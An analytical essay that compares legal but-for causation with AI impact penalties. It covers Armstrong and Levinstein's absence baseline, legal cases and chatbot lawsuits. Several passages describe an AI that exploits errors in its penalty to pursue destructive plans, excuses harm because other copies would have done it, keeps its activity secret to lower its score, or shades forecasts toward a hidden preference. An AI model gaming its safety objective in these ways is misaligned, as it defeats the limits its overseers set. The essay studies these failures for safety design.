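# What legal but-for causation teaches about defining an AI's counterfactual absence

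## The but-for test and the AI penalty built like it

Under the but-for test, a person's conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries use the test in tort law, where an injured person sues for compensation, and in criminal law, where the state often has to show that the accused caused a death or an injury.

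AI safety researchers arrived at a very similar comparison while trying to design AI systems that do a job without disturbing much else. One way to formalize that goal is to compare the world in which the AI is running with a world in which nobody ever switched it on, and to reduce the AI's reward more the further apart the two worlds are. This reduction is an impact penalty. The state or course of events that the AI's world is compared with is the baseline, and a baseline in which the AI was never switched on is an absence baseline.

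Judges and AI designers therefore both need to know what would have happened without the agent. Lawyers have worked with this question for much longer, and they know fairly well where it leads to bad answers, mostly in cases where something else would have caused the same harm. The two comparisons are not identical, and whether the AI penalty fails in the same cases depends on how similar they are.

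### The test in court

The standard teaching case in English law is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, from 1968. Three night watchmen came to a hospital's casualty department on the morning of 1 January 1966. They had been vomiting since drinking tea about three hours earlier. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who did not come to see them and said they should go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

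The judge agreed with the widow that the hospital owed the men a duty of care and had failed in it. The duty arose because the men had come in and received advice there; a department that had shut its doors would probably have owed them nothing. But the judge found that Mr Barnett would have died even with proper care, because there was little or no chance of the antidote reaching him in time. The neglect was therefore not a cause of his death, and the widow received no damages.

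The but-for test does not treat the bad doctor in this story as a cause of the patient's death, though many people who hear the story want to, because the test ignores how badly someone behaved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, much of the test's appeal is that it identifies whether an act made a difference to what happened, which people seem to care about both when they explain events and when they assign blame.

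The U.S. Supreme Court used the same test in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage sold him, and a federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the drug. Medical experts could not say whether the man would have lived without the heroin. The Court held that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation, and it used baseball to illustrate. If a team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, people would not say that. A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause. The 1–0 win also needed good pitching, and poison that kills a man already weakened by disease is a but-for cause of his death if he would have survived without it.

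Courts still use the but-for test. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024) concerns a claim over Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant that lowers the value of land. The claimant could not prove that the land would have avoided the lasting loss in value but for the council's breach of duty, because the knotweed had already reached the land and caused that loss before the breach.

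Liability requires more than passing the but-for test. The U.S. Supreme Court described causation in law as having two parts. The first is actual cause, also called factual cause or cause in fact, which the but-for test addresses. The second is legal cause, usually called proximate cause, which concerns whether a harm is closely enough connected to the conduct for the law to hold the person responsible. Suppose a man stabs a woman, and she refuses medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal will kill her. She would have lived but for the stabbing, so factual cause is easy to establish. Whether the law holds the attacker responsible for her death is a question of proximate cause.

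Proximate cause has no equally crisp test. Lawyers say that the cause must be direct, that the harm must be foreseeable, or that the connection must not be a freakish coincidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, lawyers often treat these phrases as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not, and scholars disagree about whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or policy. Still, the law has a separate step for excluding causes that are real but too remote, while the basic impact penalty has only the but-for part.

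### The penalty formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the fullest early statement of the AI version. They were thinking about very powerful systems with simple goals. A weak AI told to filter spam will probably filter spam. A powerful one might notice that shutting down the internet also works. They did not want to list every bad side effect in advance, so they proposed giving the AI this utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible:

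U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, such as filtering spam or making paperclips. R is the impact penalty, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task score. u has an upper limit, which the AI should be able to approach without much difficulty, but R has no upper limit. If u had no limit, the AI could accept an enormous penalty in return for an even larger task score.

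R needs a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never successfully comes on. They write X for the event that the switching-on works and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it fails. R is then some measure of the difference between the world given X and the world given ¬X. Their first version is:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

P(V | X) is the probability of V supposing X happens. V is a set of values for a very long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI compares the two worlds using this list because comparing them atom by atom would make every action's effects look enormous. For each possible set of values, it estimates the probability if the switch works and the probability if the switch fails. R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any set of values.

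The but-for test is a special case of this formula, in which there is a single outcome, such as a death, and the probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the death happens with the conduct and would not have happened without it, the gap is 1, and the conduct is a but-for cause. In *Barnett* the probability of death was close to 1 with the neglect and close to 1 with proper treatment, so the gap is close to 0. Armstrong and Levinstein do not mention the legal test, but their formula gives the same answer as the judge.

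Unlike a court, which examines one harm that has already happened, R covers future changes to everything on the list. It also treats good and bad changes alike. Curing a patient moves the world away from the baseline just as poisoning one does, so Armstrong and Levinstein spend a good part of the paper on ways to allow wanted effects.

### Why the switch has to be able to fail

P(V | ¬X) only makes sense if ¬X has some chance of happening. If the AI is certain to come on, the standard definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore make the switching-on depend on a signal that travels down a wire and through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. A tiny chance is enough because the size of P(V | ¬X) does not depend on how likely ¬X is, so the AI can almost always come on and the world without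 it is still well defined.

The gas probably also helps because a random flicker in it has few connections to anything else, so supposing that the signal failed changes little apart from the AI's presence. If the AI instead failed to come on only when the regional power grid went down, the world given ¬X would contain a blackout. The AI's penalty would then include all the differences between a blackout and an ordinary day, although the AI has no influence on the grid.

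A judge applying the but-for test asks what would have happened if the defendant had acted otherwise, which is a question about causes. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability, so their question is, strictly, about evidence. They ask what one should expect on learning that X, or that ¬X. In a footnote, they say that causal counterfactuals might be the better tool for someone interested in what X causes, but they keep to conditional probability for simplicity. The two approaches should mostly agree when the source of noise is well isolated. They can still differ, because people who find that the AI isn't running have learned something surprising and would likely just try to switch it on again.

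Armstrong set out the idea before the paper, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), which was largely a request for help with the mathematics. The post describes a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI. The code is sent down a wire, and it arrives intact if a chance event X comes out as 1 but is erased if X comes out as 0. The master forecasts the future for each value of X, and the penalty is the difference between the two forecasts. Armstrong started from the thought that the most important thing to know about a superintelligent AI is what it wants. If the AI has little impact, its wants should hardly matter, and a world without it should look much like the world with it. When the later paper appeared online, Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, introduced it as a write-up of these earlier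 ideas.

How to set μ is an open problem in the paper. One could start with a very large value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is not especially safe, because a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next one might take it straight past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour. In some cases there may be no good setting, because the mere news that the AI had done something could spread and change economic policy or the course of AI research. They therefore suggest putting the AI in a sealed box so that people outside can't find out whether it is on, and its mere existence adds as little as possible to R.

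### A pond

For example, a pump system might earn 10 for draining a pond that holds 100 units of water. The penalty subtracts 1 for every unit of water lost relative to the baseline, the world in which nobody switched the system on.

Suppose nothing else threatens the pond. Without the pump system, the pond would still hold 100 units, so draining it brings a penalty of 100 and a reward of 10, for a total of −90. Leaving it alone scores 0, so the system does not drain it, as its designers hoped.

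The result depends on how much water the pond would have held without the system. If that figure were 5 units, draining the pond would bring a penalty of 5 and a reward of 10, so the system would drain it, even though the same pump would still remove the same 100 units. With these numbers, the system drains the pond whenever the measured loss is below 10.

Legal theorists have names for cases where much the same harm would have happened without the defendant. In preemption, one cause produces the harm before a second cause can, as when a fire burns down a house shortly before the arrival of another fire that would have destroyed it. In overdetermination, two or more causes act together but not all of them were needed, as when two large fires merge and then burn the house. A substitute cause would have acted only because the defendant, or the AI, was absent.

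The but-for test can give the result "not a cause" in all of these situations, as it did in *Barnett*. That result seems right in *Barnett*, since the arsenic killed Mr Barnett and the doctor's neglect contributed nothing, but it seems plainly wrong for a person whose fire reached the house first. The test cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on whether the harm would have happened anyway. The penalty for the pump system uses even less information, a single number for the water that would have been there.

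### Judging the past and steering the future

Courts mostly apply the but-for test after a harm, to decide who is legally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which criminal law serves retributive justice (people who culpably cause harm deserve punishment) and tort law serves corrective justice (people who culpably cause harm owe the victim compensation). An impact penalty is meant to change what the pump system does next, not to assign blame.

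The contrast is not complete, because legal economists also see liability as a way to steer behaviour. People who expect to pay for the harm they cause will take more care. Some of these economists would define a legal cause as whatever raises the probability of the harm. That is similar to what Armstrong and Levinstein compute, which suggests that the economists' side of the legal debate is closer to the AI penalty. Still, courts apply even the legal rules meant as incentives, and they have ways of coping with a bad test that an impact penalty lacks.

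Judges can decline to follow a test when they notice that it has given an absurd result. If two fires were each big enough to burn the house, judges reject the but-for test's implication that neither of them burned it. They also have other rules they can apply. Burrage escaped the twenty-year minimum for causing a death, but nobody disputed that he was guilty of distributing heroin. And someone other than the defendant works out what would have happened in the defendant's absence.

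With the penalty, the AI does this calculation itself. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems, because the AI computes R from its own probability estimates and they are not fully reassured that it would keep those estimates sound if it could modify itself. Even with sound estimates, the AI chooses whichever possible action scores best. If the formula gives a destructive plan a penalty of zero, the AI has no reason to reject the result as absurd, and may well choose the plan because of the mistake. A court that makes the same mistake reaches one wrong verdict, whereas an error in the penalty gives the AI an incentive to exploit it, and the more capable the AI is, the better it will be at finding situations where the error improves its score.

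In a comment under the 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, predicted that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI. He thought a huge penalty to minimise would lead the AI to exert a lot of power. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. It is therefore enough to find a penalty that is reliably above 1 for massive nanotechnology and below the task's worth for some useful action.

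Christiano's arithmetic is right, and it rebuts the claim that any such penalty must push the AI towards drastic action. But it works only if the penalty is "reliably" large whenever the AI does something large. A but-for comparison does not guarantee that when something else would have done the same thing.

### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

The absence baseline is now one option among several. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field and split the problem into three parts: choosing a baseline, measuring the distance from it, and predicting what an action will do. They grouped Armstrong and Levinstein's never-switched-on world with baselines in which the AI is on but has never acted. They also considered two other baselines, the state of the world when the AI started and the world in which the AI does nothing from now on. They found problems with all of them.

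Recent work mostly keeps the formula's structure but no longer uses the AI's absence as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still cites Armstrong and Levinstein, and describes the usual baseline in this literature as a scenario where the agent takes no action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, subtract from each action's score a weighted penalty for departing from a cautious default action. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the outcome minus β times a harm rate, where β corresponds to μ and the harm rate compares the chosen action with a reference action. One of its examples compares surgery for early-stage patients with less invasive treatment. Because this formula penalises only harm, it is closer to tort law than R is.

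*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact one of five objectives for an AI that stays open to correction and shutdown. The weights rank them strictly, with low impact fourth and the task last. The one-step version compares the AI's action with an imaginary "do nothing" action that leaves the world exactly as it is. This is quite different from the AI being absent, because a world without the AI would keep changing and people would keep acting in it.

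Researchers have also applied simpler side-effect penalties to agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), such agents could grant each other favours, some of which ("trap favors") could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harm to that team cut the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted favours less often (70.5% of the time, down from 77.5%), so some of the extra safety came from helping less. The penalty applied to one kind of harm that the experimenters chose beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about a general measure of impact. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes how to grade agents that operate a computer. An unrequested extra, such as an additional item in a shopping cart, almost always means that the agent has failed the task. It also lowers the score for how the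 agent went about the task, by more if the side effect is serious.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes its approach from insurance. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes certain outside things, such as financial ledgers or production systems, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. The contract fixes the null action in advance, because an operator who could choose it after seeing the price would pick whichever default made the agent's effect look smallest.

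## What exactly is removed when the AI is "absent"

Fixing the null action in advance stops an operator from gaming it, but somebody still has to decide what it is. Every but-for question has this difficulty, because "Would this have happened without the defendant?" has no answer until someone specifies what to remove from the world and what to put in its place. Different choices can change whether the defendant counts as a cause, even when the facts are the same.

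### The speeding tram

*Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1899, shows how much freedom there is in choosing what to remove. Berry drove a tram through the borough, where an ordinance limited trams to eight miles an hour. He was going considerably faster than that in a violent windstorm when a large chestnut tree blew down onto the tram's roof and injured him. He sued the borough, and the jury found that it had been negligent in leaving the tree standing. The borough argued that Berry's speeding was the real cause, because it had brought him under the tree at the moment it fell.

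This is hard to fault as but-for reasoning. Suppose Berry did sixteen miles an hour over the half mile before the tree. At eight, he would have been a quarter of a mile away when the tree fell, and it would have landed on empty track. But he could have obeyed the limit in other ways. If he had slowed down only for the last forty feet, he would have been about twenty feet short when the tree came down, and might have run into the trunk. If he had set off two minutes earlier and kept to eight all the way, the tree would still have hit him.

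The judges called the borough's argument ingenious but "somewhat sophistical". They thought it "the merest chance" that his speed had put him there at that moment. The tree could as easily have hit a slow tram, and a fast one might have escaped it. They seem to have been considering the risks of speeding in general. A tram at sixteen miles an hour spends half as long under any given tree as one at eight, so speeding hardly makes falling trees more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar rule among the patterns in decided cases, that people are not liable for a harm their act did not make more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without the act.

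The borough also argued that the speed had made Berry's injuries worse. The judges conceded that it might have, but they saw no way for a jury to distinguish his injuries from those a man would have suffered in a similar accident at eight miles an hour. They had changed the comparison without saying so, by assuming that the slower tram would also have been under the tree when it fell.

### Removing only what was wrong

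Courts usually remove only the wrongful part of what the defendant did, which Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, calls the tortious aspect. If a speeding driver hits someone, the court asks whether the excess speed contributed to the injury, and the driver stays on the road in the imagined world. Two earlier scholars, Robert Keeton and Leon Green, preferred to ask about the conduct as a whole. That makes the causal question almost trivial, since a driver who had stayed at home would have hit nobody. Liability then depends almost entirely on a later question, whether the harm matches the risk that made the conduct wrongful. According to Wright, the courts have clearly rejected this approach.

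The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that many American courts rely on, has used both approaches. Its 1938 text on very dangerous activities covered harm from "that which makes the activity ultrahazardous". The 1977 text covers harm "resulting from the activity" and adds a separate limit on the kind of harm. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the claim fails on causation under the 1938 wording, because the dynamite played no part in the injury. Under the 1977 wording, the haulage did cause the injury, and the claim fails only because of the limit on the kind of harm.

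Jane Stapleton, another torts scholar, agrees with Wright about focusing on the wrongful aspect of the conduct, but Wright thinks she describes it too loosely. In one of his examples, someone leaves a loaded gun lying around, and a child picks it up and drops it on her foot. Leaving the gun there contributed to the injury, but the fact that it was loaded didn't. Describing the conduct as "leaving a gun" misses that difference. Wright therefore wants the description to include whatever made the act wrongful, and proof that those circumstances also contributed to the injury.

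Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009) gives a procedure for negligence cases. One identifies the injury and the supposedly negligent conduct, then imagines a world in which that conduct is just different enough to be non-negligent and nothing else has changed. One then asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided. For example, a man who sues over a missing warning will probably lose if he admits that he would never have read one.

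Robertson corrects the defendant's conduct instead of deleting the defendant, and this choice can change the result. If the antidote could have reached Mr Barnett in time, a careful doctor would have saved him, so the neglect would count as a cause. Deleting the doctor would give the opposite result, because Mr Barnett would still have died with no doctor there.

The procedure doesn't settle everything, though. In Berry, we would slow the tram to eight miles an hour and change nothing else. The tram would then be nowhere near the tree when it fell, so the speeding is a but-for cause. The Pennsylvania judges reached the opposite result because they also considered chance and foresight, which no choice of what to remove can account for.

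### No chatbot, or a safer one?

Suits against chatbot makers raise the same problem. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. In the complaint, quoted by the Daily Journal, their lawyers blamed "deliberate design choices". In the world the parents have in mind, their son still uses ChatGPT, but it cuts off conversations about self-harm.

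Much of OpenAI's answer fits a different comparison, with a world in which there was no chatbot and Raine would have been in danger anyway. ThePrint reports the company's position that ChatGPT did not cause the death and that Raine had described risk factors going back several years before he first used it. The company also counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals help OpenAI if the comparison is with no chatbot, but much less if it is with a safer chatbot, which would presumably have made them too. OpenAI also argues that the boy's misuse of the product was the cause, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Like the borough in Berry's case, the company picks the injured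 person's conduct as the thing to correct.

Earlier risk factors would not defeat the claim by themselves, because a harm can have several but-for causes. Wright describes a defence lawyer who missed this, or pretended to, in *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 California case about a child who drowned. The lawyer argued that the claim had to fail if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell* for California's rule that negligence must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. That rule does not help a jury decide whether to compare what happened with a world with no chatbot or a world with a better one.

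Several later suits follow the Raines' approach. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, both of which presuppose that people still use the product, but with a different design or a warning. The pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* alleges that bad medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He could also use a comparison with no chatbot at all, since he might then have gone to a doctor sooner.

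A claim that a safer chatbot would have prevented an injury must also show both that the other design would have lowered the risk beforehand and that its absence contributed to this injury. Wright criticises two scholars of product liability, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, for merging these questions. If a new safeguard would prevent 30% of such deaths, it is a better design, but on that figure alone any particular death would more likely than not have happened anyway.

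The injury needs specifying as well. Two related lawsuits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is about whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, but his order did not decide causation in either. A safer chatbot might have prevented one death and not the other, so the but-for test can give different answers for the same conversations.

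Even "no chatbot" is ambiguous about who loses access. When Tech Justice Law announced three suits in October 2026, it quoted a parent who objected to OpenAI being free to talk to children at all, which suggests a world where adults keep the product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a California judge's order that OpenAI keep one man's account locked for a few weeks, which leaves everyone else's access unchanged.

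### Four ways to remove an AI

Someone who writes "the AI is absent" into an impact penalty could likewise mean several things. They could mean that this copy never starts, although other copies do, that no copy of the model runs anywhere, or that nobody ever set up the project that built it. One could also keep the AI running and remove only the public's knowledge that it exists. That is hardly an absence, but a good part of an AI's influence may come from people knowing about it.

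These removals give different results for the pond if we add some history. While developing the pump system, the company's engineers dug a test channel, which will drain 40 of the pond's 100 units over the summer whatever anyone does. The landowner wanted the pond lowered by 20 units, then read about the pump system in a newspaper and ordered the company to drain the pond completely. If this copy of the system fails to start, the company will start another. The system now considers draining the pond, for its usual reward of 10.

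| What the baseline removes | Water left in the baseline | Penalty for draining | Total score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| This running copy | 0 (another copy drains it) | 0 | +10 |
| Public knowledge of the system | 40 (the channel takes 40, the system pumps 20) | 40 | −30 |
| Every copy of the model | 60 (only the channel takes water) | 60 | −50 |
| The project that built it | 100 (nobody digs the channel) | 100 | −90 |

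Removing only the running copy is the easiest version of absence to imagine, but it is also the one that lets the system cause harm, such as draining a pond, without being held responsible. Each copy's actions could be excused on the grounds that another copy would have done the same thing, which becomes a serious problem when many copies act together.

Removing the whole project avoids that excuse but makes the AI responsible for things it never did. A system that left its pump off would still score −40 because engineers dug a channel before the system existed. It would also have a reason to fill in the channel. And someone would have to estimate what the engineers, investors and rival companies would have done over several years without the project, which is far harder than estimating what happens if a switch fails.

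Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is closest to removing the running copy. It is a world where the designers have already built the AI, and may have told people about it, but the signal to turn it on never arrives. Whatever the project did earlier happens whether or not the signal arrives, so the comparison excludes it.

### Why hide the AI in a box?

The news that the AI has been switched on does not cancel out, because it exists only in the world given X. In the pond example, neighbours who hear that the system is running might take 15 units for their cattle before it can pump anything, and the system would then score −15 despite having done nothing.

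If the system could not affect this loss, the loss would matter little, because the same 15 would come off the score of every option. But the system may be able to keep the neighbours from finding out, or bring in 15 units of water from somewhere else. The penalty would then reward it for secrecy or extra interference, neither of which has anything to do with its task.

The sealed box is meant to keep such news from getting out. People usually propose boxes to keep an AI from affecting the outside world, but here the penalty is supposed to do that. Armstrong and Levinstein would also leave the AI's own electricity use off the list of measurements, since it would reveal whether the AI was on. Electricity use over a wider area could stay on the list if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from noise.

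An empty box creates a new difficulty. It would never send a sensible message, so any such message would show that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting something else in the box to answer if the AI doesn't start, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. The AI's absence then means a box containing, for example, a chatbot. The AI can keep its impact low by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which is safe but not very useful.

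One proposal for getting useful work from the AI compares only worlds in which people later make a particular announcement. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, its stand-in would pick one at random, and people make the announcement if the recommended stock does best. A random pick would lead to the announcement one time in a thousand, so the AI's success resembles a lucky guess and isn't penalized, while its other effects still count. The method requires a stand-in with some chance of success. It also requires secrecy, which is hard to arrange for a product like ChatGPT that the public uses every day.

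### Removing only the effect of an answer

Designers can also leave the AI in place and remove the influence of a single answer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Its predictions could still change what happens, since people act on them. One proposed remedy is to ask it how likely an event is, assuming the answer has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes it at once.

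If the system is certain that people will read its answer, the premise "nobody reads this answer" has probability zero. Conditioning on that premise can then mean dividing by zero, which is the problem that led Armstrong and Levinstein to give their switch a chance to fail. Any forecast is consistent with such a premise, so a system with a hidden preference could choose whichever forecast it liked. Designers could refuse questions whose premise is close to impossible, or treat the premise as an intervention, an imagined change from outside, instead of as something the system learns.

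Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, raises an objection that these repairs don't address. Whoever asks the question will read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it describes the wrong world. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks about her startup's chances, knowing that investors will also see the answer. A forecast of 10% might scare them off and so prove correct, but a forecast of 90% might also make itself correct. An honest system therefore has more than one right answer, and picking one would be a decision about the founder's future.

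Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule. Under a mild assumption, one end is the no-influence answer, which is the probability if the system gives no information. The other end is the probability reached by repeatedly announcing the latest forecast and updating it. If the startup has a 30% chance when the system gives no information, and repeated announcements lower this to 10%, the report is "10% to 30%". But Heitzig models "no information" as a refusal to answer, and investors who see the system refuse may draw conclusions that they wouldn't have drawn if nobody had asked.

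*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also uses silence as a baseline. Before releasing an answer, the paper's system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it answers and if it stays silent. It converts each probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. If the harm has a 1% chance after silence and a 2% chance after an answer, the increase is about 0.7. The check does not measure harm from the system's existence, because the system exists in both cases.

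### Three absent drivers

To compare the options, suppose a self-driving car is doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. It needs 36 metres to stop, so it hits her. At 30 mph, it would have stopped in 23 metres.

If the baseline is a car that never left the garage, the collision counts in full, but so does every journey the car makes and every delay it causes to other traffic. This gives an odd view of ordinary life if the same baseline applies to all the other drivers, because anyone who has to drive slower than they could on an empty road is then suffering an impact from everybody else.

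Another possibility is a stepwise baseline, in which the AI does nothing in place of its latest action and everything earlier stays the same. With nobody steering or braking, the car would have hit the pedestrian at 40, so the real car's late braking counts as an improvement. A swerve that injured someone less badly might also count as one. Doing nothing is often one of the worst options on a road, so almost any other action looks good by comparison.

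A car driven with reasonable care would have been doing 30 miles an hour and would have stopped seven metres short of the pedestrian, so the injury counts against the speeding car. If the pedestrian had been only 15 metres ahead, the careful car would have hit her too. The garage baseline would still count the collision, but the reasonable-care baseline would count only the difference in severity, which with ordinary braking is the difference between hitting her at about 37 miles an hour and at about 23. The judges in Berry's case thought a jury had no way to make this kind of comparison, but an engineer with a good simulator often could.

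AI researchers have debated these baselines without finding one that is obviously natural. Another baseline could be what a person expected the car to do, which fits the everyday feeling that an impact is a surprise. But someone would have to collect those expectations, and people often have no definite expectation or several that conflict.

Comparing the AI's conduct with reasonable care gives the most sensible results in the car example, and negligence law uses the same comparison. But impact penalties were supposed to work without a definition of good behaviour. An engineer who can fully describe careful conduct might as well tell the AI to behave that way, without using a penalty.

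The alternatives also require value judgments, since someone has to choose the measurements and decide between the garage and the passive car. But those judgments are less demanding, because we can imagine the pump switched off without knowing what a good pump operator does.

Wright's account of tort law suggests a better reply, which is to make the value judgment about what counts as wrongful first, and then ask the factual question of whether the wrongful aspect contributed to the harm. People could therefore settle the standard of care before the AI runs, and leave it only the factual question. For cars, legislators and courts have already set much of that standard, though not all of it. Sugar Notch limited the speed of Berry's tram, but that limit didn't settle whether a careful driver would take a tram out in a violent windstorm.

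The reply is much weaker for a very capable AI doing something that no careful person has ever done, because there is no standard to borrow. A reasonable-care baseline also changes the penalty so that it measures misconduct, and large effects are allowed if they come from acceptable conduct. If a careful contractor with a valid order would drain the pond, the AI can drain all 100 units without penalty. People probably want this baseline for a car, but it gives up the main protection that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, a limit on large effects that nobody had thought to forbid.

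## Preemption: when a backup would have done the same

The answer to a but-for question depends on both what we remove from the imagined world and what we leave in it. If something we leave in would have done the same harm soon afterwards, whoever did the harm first doesn't count as its cause under the test.

Suppose Ann carelessly starts a fire north of a farmhouse, and Ben, who has never met her, carelessly starts another to the south. Ann's fire reaches the house at two o'clock. Ben's fire arrives at half past two, but Ann's has preempted it by burning the house to the ground.

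If only one of Ann and Ben had set a fire, that fire would still have destroyed the house, so neither fire is a but-for cause of its destruction. That is the right answer for Ben, who was careless but burned nothing, and the wrong one for Ann, whose fire burned the house down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law holds people in Ann's position liable for the harm, but not people in Ben's.

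Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, thinks the but-for test errs by finding too few causes. If changing something would have changed the outcome, it is hard to deny that it contributed, though the judges in Berry's case might have denied it. For an impact penalty, missing a cause is more dangerous than wrongly counting one, because the AI is not penalized for harm the formula misses. Dyrkolbotn also argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. For Ben's fire, the evidence is that the house had already burned down when the fire arrived.

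### Backups on the way and backups in waiting

Ben's fire was on its way to the house whatever Ann did. Other backups start only if the first attempt fails. For example, a gunman shoots and kills a man while a second gunman watches from a roof, ready to fire if the first one misses. The second gunman never fires. The but-for test clears the first gunman here as well, because the second would otherwise have killed the man.

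A backup like the man on the roof is a substitute cause, and it's harder to be sure about. Witnesses can see a fire on the next hill and estimate when it would have arrived. What the second gunman would have done depends on his nerve and his aim, and nobody ever tested either. (If the backup is innocent, such as a fire started by lightning, one can also ask whether the person who got there first should pay less. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, warn that people often confuse that question with the but-for test.)

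Legal theorists have argued since the 1920s about a harder case. A man is about to cross a desert with a single can of water. One enemy secretly poisons the water. Another, unaware of the poison, makes a hole in the can, and the water drains away before the man drinks any. He dies of thirst on the third day, whereas the poison would have killed him on the first.

The man would have died of thirst even without the poison, because the can would still have leaked, and if there had been no hole he would have drunk the poison. Under the test, neither enemy caused the death, again, but people who agree at once about Ann and Ben tend to disagree about this case. The hole caused the thirst that killed him, but whoever made it deprived him only of water that would have killed him sooner, and gave him two more days of life.

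### Describing the harm more finely

One repair keeps the but-for test but describes the harm more precisely. We ask whether the house would have burned down at two o'clock, from the north, rather than just whether it would have burned down. Without Ann's fire, it would not have burned down at that time and from that direction, so her fire is a cause. Ben's fire is not a cause, because it made no difference to that event.

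The official commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, uses this method when two people each give a victim an immediately fatal wound at the same time. According to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the commentary describes the result as "death from two mortal wounds". That result could not have occurred without both wounds, so each attacker is a but-for cause.

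I doubt that anyone would choose this description without already believing that both wounds mattered.

How we describe the traveller's death determines what counts as a but-for cause. The hole in the can is a but-for cause of "death from thirst", while the poison is a but-for cause of "death in the desert with poisoned supplies".

We can't avoid choosing by describing the harm in complete detail, because that would count too many things as causes. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give the example of a pedestrian who happens to be nearby when someone shoots a man named Jones. The pedestrian exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the bullet. Without the pedestrian, Jones would not have died in precisely the way he did, so the pedestrian becomes a cause of his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise objects that a description detailed enough to deal with every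 counterexample seems to make everything a cause of everything else.

An impact penalty has the same difficulty. Weather is chaotic, so almost anything an AI does will eventually move most of the air molecules in the atmosphere. If the penalty counted every molecule, it would be about the same for all the AI's options and would no longer affect which one the AI chose. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by using a coarser list of measurements, but a backup can then hide the AI's effect, because the pond is empty in both worlds and the list doesn't include who emptied it.

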